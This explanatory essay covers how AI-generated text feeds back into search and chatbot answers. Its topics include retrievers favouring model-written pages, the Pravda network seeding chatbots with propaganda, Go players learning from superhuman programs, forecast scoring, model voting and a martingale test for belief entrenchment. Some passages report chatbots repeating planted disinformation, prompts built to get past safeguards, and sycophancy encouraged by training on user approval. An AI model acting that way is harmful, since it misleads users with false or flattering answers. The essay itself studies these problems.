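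*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers an explanation for why retrievers can favour model-written text. In training collections, the passages labelled relevant differ from the others in fluency and in how specific their words are. Model-written text differs from human text in similar ways, so a retriever can learn to judge relevance by style. The paper reports two methods that reduce this bias.

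Other ranking methods may not have this bias. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that keyword-matching systems vary in whether they prefer model-written text. In an experiment for *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model that graded documents for relevance did not strongly favour model-written versions. The bias therefore seems to come largely from how developers train retrievers, so they can take steps to reduce it.

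### What happens as model-written pages fill the index

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 queries, then added 20 model-written articles per query, one at a time. When these articles made up 67% of the pages, they made up about 80% of the top ten results. The accuracy of the system's answers stayed between 68% and 71%.

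Accuracy held up partly because about 67% of the articles were factually correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. A model had written each article by combining several originals, which may have removed some of their individual errors. But all the articles on a query drew on the same ten pages, so ten articles in the results provided less evidence than ten independent sources would. The researchers had also told the model to write like a specialist in search rankings and to include distinctive keywords, so the articles' high ranking doesn't purely reflect a preference for machine writing.

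In a second test, the added articles contained deliberate factual errors. When these articles made up 67% of the pages, a keyword-based ranker gave them 19% of the top ten places, and answer accuracy fell from 68% to 66%. A ranker based on a language model excluded almost all of them. But Yu and colleagues did not build these articles from the original pages, so they may have been easier to rank lower than a false article that closely imitates a good one.

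In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied a tighter loop, in which a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. In the most realistic version, the search could return either these articles or the original pages. They used GPT-5.2 to generate ten answers per round to each of 742 questions, such as which restaurants or products are best. All ten answers named exactly the same items for 7% of questions at the start and 74% at the end.

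Models cited articles based on their own answers more often than expected from those articles' share of the pages. A model that does the same with facts could give its own mistake more weight than a human correction. But Druck and Smith left out questions with a single correct answer, so they measured a loss of variety, not of accuracy. They also added no new human-written pages, which would probably slow this loss on the real web.

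Much of the text that could feed such a loop may already be online. An AI-text detector classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as at least partly AI-written, up from 38.9% in January. Most of the questions ChatGPT was answering compared products, businesses or places, which attract a lot of marketing. For the other questions, the June figure was 27.5%. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can report first-hand evidence, so these figures do not measure what share of citations are circular.

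### The Pravda network

Some people publish false pages in the hope that chatbots will find them. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Sadeghi and Blachez's NewsGuard report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network's 150 sites produce nothing original, but collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Millions of pages can therefore come from a few sources.

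Other websites then make those origins harder to see. The think tank ISD found about 900 sites that had linked to Pravda articles within a year. Just over 80% of the citations it reviewed treated the articles as credible. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors cited Pravda sites and that ChatGPT and Gemini used Pravda content in their answers. A claim from one Telegram channel could reach a chatbot through a Pravda site, a blog and Wikipedia, and appear to have three sources.

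NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false story in 34% of answers, refuted it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%. Sadeghi and Blachez took this as evidence that the network was succeeding in its plan to influence chatbots.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes both the figure and the explanation. It objects that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and failed to separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. It argues that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover.

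In April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times each and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the claim. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow prompts about details largely absent from mainstream coverage. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations.

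This supports the view that missing sources matter, but it does not rule out deliberate seeding. The researchers describe their study as small and preliminary, and they acknowledge that people can create data voids. Someone who invents a story also creates a void, because no reliable source has had a reason to cover it. Osmanovic Thunström's fake eye condition worked this way. Seeding and scarcity probably both contribute, with planted pages having the most influence where nobody has published anything better.

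Newer tests fit this explanation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, in which Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.

Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, a Latvian news report, gives much lower figures from the British think tank Demos. Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a Russian organization under EU sanctions. In 16.6% of cases, the models used the organization's material in a way that could spread its propaganda, and they rejected the claims in 52% of answers. The choice of subjects probably explains much of the gap, but the two groups also tested different models and counted different things. Neither group's rate applies to ordinary users' questions, because few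 of those concern subjects that only propagandists have written about.

In a data void, a chatbot could reply that it had found no reliable source, but this has become less common. According to NewsGuard figures cited in the EBU report, chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after they had started searching the web.

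### When looking something up corrects an error

Retrieval is most likely to correct a belief when someone can trace the answer to an observation, such as a measurement, an official record or a witness. In one EBU test, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for a claim about Musk. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and linked to a paywalled newspaper article, so a reader without a subscription could not find out who had first made the claim or why.

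A system also has to count the separate origins of a claim instead of the pages that repeat it. Five articles based on one press release count as one source, while two people who measured something separately count as two. Even separate sources can share a mistake, as the papers that took learning styles for granted did.

Dates help only if they show when someone observed what the page reports. A model can rewrite a 2006 article today, and the new page will look current. The broadcaster Yle found that, on developing stories, assistants often combined reports from different times into one misleading account. But always preferring the newest pages means passing over pages from before chatbots existed, which cannot have copied from chatbots.

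Finally, readers have to open the sources, which takes time, and they may have used the chatbot to save time. According to GDI, 60% of searches end without a click. In BBC research that the EBU report cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. A reader who opens a link can discover that the page does not support the claim, even if she knows nothing about the subject. She would also have to follow the page's own sources to discover that its writer got the claim from a chatbot.

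## Questions whose answers can be checked and questions whose answers cannot

Tracing a claim to its source helps most when the source is a test that other people can repeat. A belief loop corrects errors more easily if the test is quick, cheap and public. If the test is slow or expensive, many claims go unchecked from one round of the loop to the next, and if it is private, only the people who ran it can use it to correct their beliefs.

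| Question | How soon a test can settle it | What the test costs | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this program sort a list correctly? | Seconds | Almost nothing | Anyone who runs it |
| Who won this game of Go? | Hours | Almost nothing | Anyone with the record |
| Which party will win the next election? | Months or years | Only the wait | Everyone |
| Does matching lessons to learning styles help? | A school year or more | A controlled trial | Anyone who can read the trial |
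| Should a school spend its money on music or on sport? | No agreed test | – | – |

A question can move along this scale. A forecast, for example, becomes easy to check once the event has happened.

### How a correct minority can win

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis described when group members who have the right answer can persuade the rest. They called an answer demonstrable if the group shares a system of rules, such as arithmetic, and has enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must also know enough to recognize the right answer, and those who are right need the ability, time and motivation to explain it. The more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer correct members a group needs in order to agree on it.

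Suppose five people work on a problem separately and each has a 30% chance of solving it. If one correct person can convince the rest, the group succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If three of the five have to be right before the group accepts the answer, it succeeds only 16% of the time.

A model that learns how often authors give each answer works more like the second group. Of the 112 papers on learning styles, only one tested the idea. A reader who knows why a controlled test outweighs an assumption could change her mind because of that paper, but a count of all 112 would still favour the myth.

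*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how often a team fails to pick a right answer that one of its members gave. Each team consisted of copies of the same model, and the study tested 13 fairly small models. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time. At least one of 30 copies was right on 54% of the problems, but voting was hardly more accurate than a single copy. When five copies saw each other's answers and revised their own twice, accuracy rose to 62%.

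On Fermi questions, at least one of 30 copies came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 57% of the time. The average of their estimates came that close only 33% of the time, and revision changed the result by less than one percentage point.

A copy can check a step of arithmetic more easily than a rough guess, which would explain the difference. But copies that saw one other answer improved as much on the school problems as copies that saw 29. Most of the models had to answer before giving reasons, so much of the improvement probably came from a second chance to work the problem out.

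### What Go players learned from superhuman programs

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go, and similar programs soon became available to players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. A move scored 97 out of 100 if it left the player with a 52% chance of winning when the preferred move would have given 55%.

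Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Every game before then had a clear winner, but the result of a game is weak evidence of how good any one move was. If one move wins 51% of games and another 50%, even 10,000 games with each would not reliably show which is better. The new programs could rate every move within seconds.

Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never recorded before. After the programs appeared, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. New moves had previously scored 0.61 points below comparable familiar ones. That gap shrank to about 0.09, though new moves were still no better on average than familiar ones.

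To test whether players had only memorized the programs' moves, the researchers removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, even though 99% of games no longer followed any previously recorded sequence by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

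These results rule out memorizing whole games as the only explanation. But players can also memorize a pattern in one corner of the board and use it in an otherwise new game. For example, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes two games, from 1916 and 2017, that contain the same five-move sequence at different points. A test based on complete sequences would miss this kind of copying.

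There is evidence for both copying and understanding. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research showing that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concluded that seeing an AI's reasoning seems to improve human decisions. In a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters*, players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This supports the view that the programs caused the improvement, but does not show how much of it was understanding.

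The programs overturned only some of what players believed. Beheim analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually quickly in 2018, but the rate of change then returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared. Later programs learned without human games and still arrived at many openings that people already preferred. Centuries of play seem to have corrected a good deal of opening theory before programs could help.

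### Forecasts, where the truth arrives late

Anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known, but a single outcome is weak evidence about who forecasts well. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. The second is less accurate, but she scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time.

Over many such questions, the first forecaster wins. With the squared-error score from Douven's test of 15 models, where lower is better, her expected score is 0.24 and the other's is 0.25. This gap is twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, only after about 400 unrelated questions. Douven's 2026 test had only 94 questions, so the gap would be about as large as the typical chance difference. The small advantage of his weighted forecast over always answering 50% is therefore also uncertain.

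A second problem with waiting is that later models may learn from text that repeats earlier models' forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. If a developer releases a model every six months, about six versions will answer questions about an event three years away before it happens.

### Health and teaching, where the truth is partial

Medical researchers can test whether a diet or treatment works, but studies are often small and sometimes contradict each other. In an April 2026 BMJ Open study, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues audited five chatbots on health questions that attract misinformation. According to HealthDay (2026), two experts rated the answers and found 49.6% of them problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. None produced a fully accurate reference list.

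The audit used chatbots from February 2025, so its rates are out of date. It also focused on subjects where misinformation is common, so 49.6% is a poor estimate for ordinary health questions. The differences between subjects may last longer. Vaccines and cancer have large trials and many published refutations of popular myths, whereas much advice on nutrition rests on weaker evidence. But developers may also have trained their chatbots more carefully on vaccines and cancer, and the audit cannot separate these explanations.

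A second HealthDay (2026) report describes a test in which ChatGPT judged whether more than 700 scientific claims were true or false. It was right about 80% of the time, or 60% after adjusting for guessing. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, ChatGPT sometimes answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

An answer key taken from published research may contain mistakes. If it is wrong on 10% of claims, a model that judged every claim correctly would score 90%, while a model that repeated the literature, mistakes included, would score 100%. A developer who picked the higher-scoring model would get the less accurate one. For example, a key based on what most papers assume about learning styles would mark a correct model wrong.

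### Moral and political questions

People who disagree about a political question often also disagree about the facts, and evidence can settle some of these factual disagreements. But people can agree on all the facts and still reach different conclusions. For example, two parents may know exactly what a music teacher and a football pitch would cost, and what pupils would gain from each, and still disagree about which the school should choose.

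Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have right answers. Even if a moral question has one, people have no agreed way to demonstrate it to someone who starts from different values. If it has none, there are no errors to correct in people's answers, because there is no truth for their beliefs to approach. Either way, a chatbot can make people's views more alike. It can also make a factual mistake about the question, for example by telling users that nearly everyone agrees on it when they do not.

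### What people use in place of the truth

When nobody can test an answer directly, developers and users rely on expert opinion, users' approval or another model's assessment. These are useful when they draw on evidence that the original model lacks, but they can also repeat a population's mistaken belief back to it.

Expert opinion can stop the collection of evidence. Beheim describes how Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the twentieth century, criticized a particular eighth move in 1996. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record, but professionals soon stopped playing it. He may well have been right, but once nobody plays a move, there are no new games that could show he was wrong.

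Experts also disagree. In a 2021 test at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, two committees judged the same papers separately, and their decisions had a correlation of only 0.58. If experts learn from the same papers or the same chatbot, their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right.

Users can approve of an answer within seconds, long before most evidence about whether health or teaching advice worked is available. A teacher can like a lesson plan for visual learners without ever finding out whether her pupils would have learned as much from a different plan. Training a model on her approval encourages sycophancy and can pass her belief in visual learners on to the next teacher.

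Ding notes that businesses increasingly use models by default to evaluate other AI systems. The Fermi questions show how such a check can become circular. Some of their reference answers are absurd, such as 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the number of a person's ancestors. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore set aside the 144 questions, out of 529, on which the median estimate from ten models differed from the reference by more than a factor of 1,000. Without these questions, the correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

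This suggests that bad answer keys explain more of the models' apparent shared error than was implied by the researchers' other study, which flagged only 5.5% of questions. But the method would also remove a question if its reference answer was right and all the models made the same enormous mistake. Someone would have to look up the true values to tell these cases apart.

### Polling many models without a checker

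*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether polling, which needs no outside information, could substitute for checking. Polling did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a later version of the same paper, reports that this held for both factual questions and forecasts, and that the models often made the same mistakes.

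*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an experiment on reasoning problems in which one model wrote several candidate answers and models from other families helped select one. This was more accurate than taking the first model's most common answer, by 8.3 percentage points on one set of olympiad problems and by 2.6 and 2.8 points on two broader tests. The gain was 20 points on a 2024 mathematics competition, but with only 30 problems, that is six more correct answers.

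Both results can be right, since mistakes on reasoning problems are probably spread over more different answers than popular misconceptions are. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar contrast between models that reasoned before answering and models that didn't. Voting among 30 copies of a model raised accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points for the two that reasoned first. For the other 11, accuracy changed by at most 1 point in either direction.

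Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an upper limit for any method that selects one of the models' answers:

accuracy ≤ 1 − share of questions on which every model is wrong

All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could be right on more than 94.8%. The correlations between models predicted that they would all fail on only about 2.3%.

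Most methods do not come close to this limit. On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. A program that learned to pick a model for each question closed about 9% of that gap, and even this could have been chance. Chen concludes that a question's wording helps little in predicting which model will be right when the best ones disagree. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company and counts only 17 shared failures, but the upper limit follows from simple logic.

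### Breaking a question into claims that someone can check

A school deciding whether to match lessons to learning styles can split the question into parts. A trial can test whether matching raises marks, and the school's accounts can show what it costs. Evidence can therefore correct wrong answers to these two parts, but how much weight to give pupils' enjoyment remains a matter of judgment.

Splitting a question into parts helps only if someone then checks the parts. If a conclusion needs five claims to be true and each has an independent 90% chance, all five are true 59% of the time. Checking three of them and correcting any mistakes raises this to 81%. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's analysis, ten models answered the Fermi questions with instructions to break each problem down. About 87% of the squared error still came from errors that averaging repeated answers could not remove.

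Choosing the parts can also introduce bias. A checker who confirmed every part might not notice what had been left out, as could happen with the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories using only true statements.

### Scoring related predictions

A claim about the distant future often implies something about the near future. Someone who expects a teaching method to transform schools by 2040 can also predict the results of a trial that ends in 2027. A record of such near-term predictions gives some evidence of their judgment, but less if the short-term and long-term results have different causes.

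Comparing related predictions can also reveal a mistake before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it will fail. At least one figure must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Changing both to 50% reduces the sum of their squared errors from 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not the law passes. But a model that gave 90% and 10% would pass the same check even if the law had no chance of passing.

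### The martingale test

A person who weighs evidence properly cannot predict which way, on average, new evidence will move her belief. If she could, she should have adjusted her belief already. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Suppose she gives a claim a 70% chance and is about to see the result of a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. She expects a positive result with probability 68%, which would raise her belief to 82%. A negative result would lower it to 44%. Her expected belief after the test is 0.68 × 82% + 0.32 × 44%, which is 70% again. Her belief is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger, so judging her only by how often her beliefs rise or fall would make her look biased when she is not.

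He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test for language models. A second model rated the belief expressed at different stages of the first model's reasoning from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted this equation across many questions:

change in belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant + random error

If *M* is zero, the earlier belief does not predict the change. A positive *M* means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which the researchers call entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, interprets a negative value as over-reaction.

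| Task | Average *M* with step-by-step reasoning | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | 0.037 | Values further from zero went with worse forecasts |
| Deciding whether to accept research papers | 0.086 | No relation shown |
| Opinions from a Reddit debating forum | 0.103 | No ground truth |

*M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. Across all the experiments, telling models to think critically lowered the average *M* only from 0.075 to 0.072. The models tested are now old, but the test needs no answer key, so researchers can repeat it on new ones. He et al. also suggest using it on systems that include both people and AI. In a belief loop, it could help show whether users' opinions keep moving further in the direction they first leaned.

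A good score does not show that a belief is true. A model that always gave learning styles a 95% chance of being real would still have an *M* of zero.

A model's forecasts can also improve while its score is bad. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to events that happen 90% of the time and a 40% chance to events that happen 10% of the time. Further reasoning moves these estimates to 80% and 20%. *M* is then 2, far above any value in the study, yet the average squared error falls from 0.18 to 0.10. The model was too cautious at first, so it was right to move further in the same direction. The forecasting results suggest that this was not the usual pattern, but they come from comparing models and prompts, which cannot establish that entrenchment caused the errors.

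Imprecise ratings also make *M* look smaller than it is. If a rating of the earlier belief is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and rating errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, a true *M* of 0.05 would appear as about −0.01. The biochemical study corrects for this by using an earlier measurement of the same belief.

### Whether skill carries over

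Developers can train models most easily on questions whose answers can be checked quickly, so it matters whether the skill carries over to other questions. Go players improved in positions that they could not have memorized as a whole, which is evidence that a skill can carry over to new cases within one game. We can infer little from this about whether a better Go player also reasons better about politics.

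The martingale results allow a rough comparison of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model. R1 received much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On the Reddit opinions, R1's average *M* across three sets of instructions was 0.051, compared with 0.101 for V3. On forecasts, R1's *M* was also about half of V3's. Training on checkable problems may therefore have reduced R1's tendency to reinforce its first view, even on questions that have no checkable answer.

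A weakness of this comparison is that *M* measures the change per step, and R1 may take more steps. Ten steps with an *M* of 0.05 would widen the gap between differing beliefs by 63%, and five steps with an *M* of 0.10 would widen it by 61%. The two models' other training also differed, and He and colleagues did not set out to test this kind of transfer.

Other evidence suggests that skill at one kind of question carries over poorly to another. The models that nearly doubled their accuracy on school mathematics when they could revise their answers hardly improved on Fermi estimates. The chatbots in the health audit answered questions about vaccines much better than questions about nutrition.

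A model may apply a method to a new subject without having the facts the method needs there. For example, a model that has learned to check its arithmetic can make no mistakes in calculating a child's dose from her weight and still give the wrong dose because the guideline it learned is out of date.
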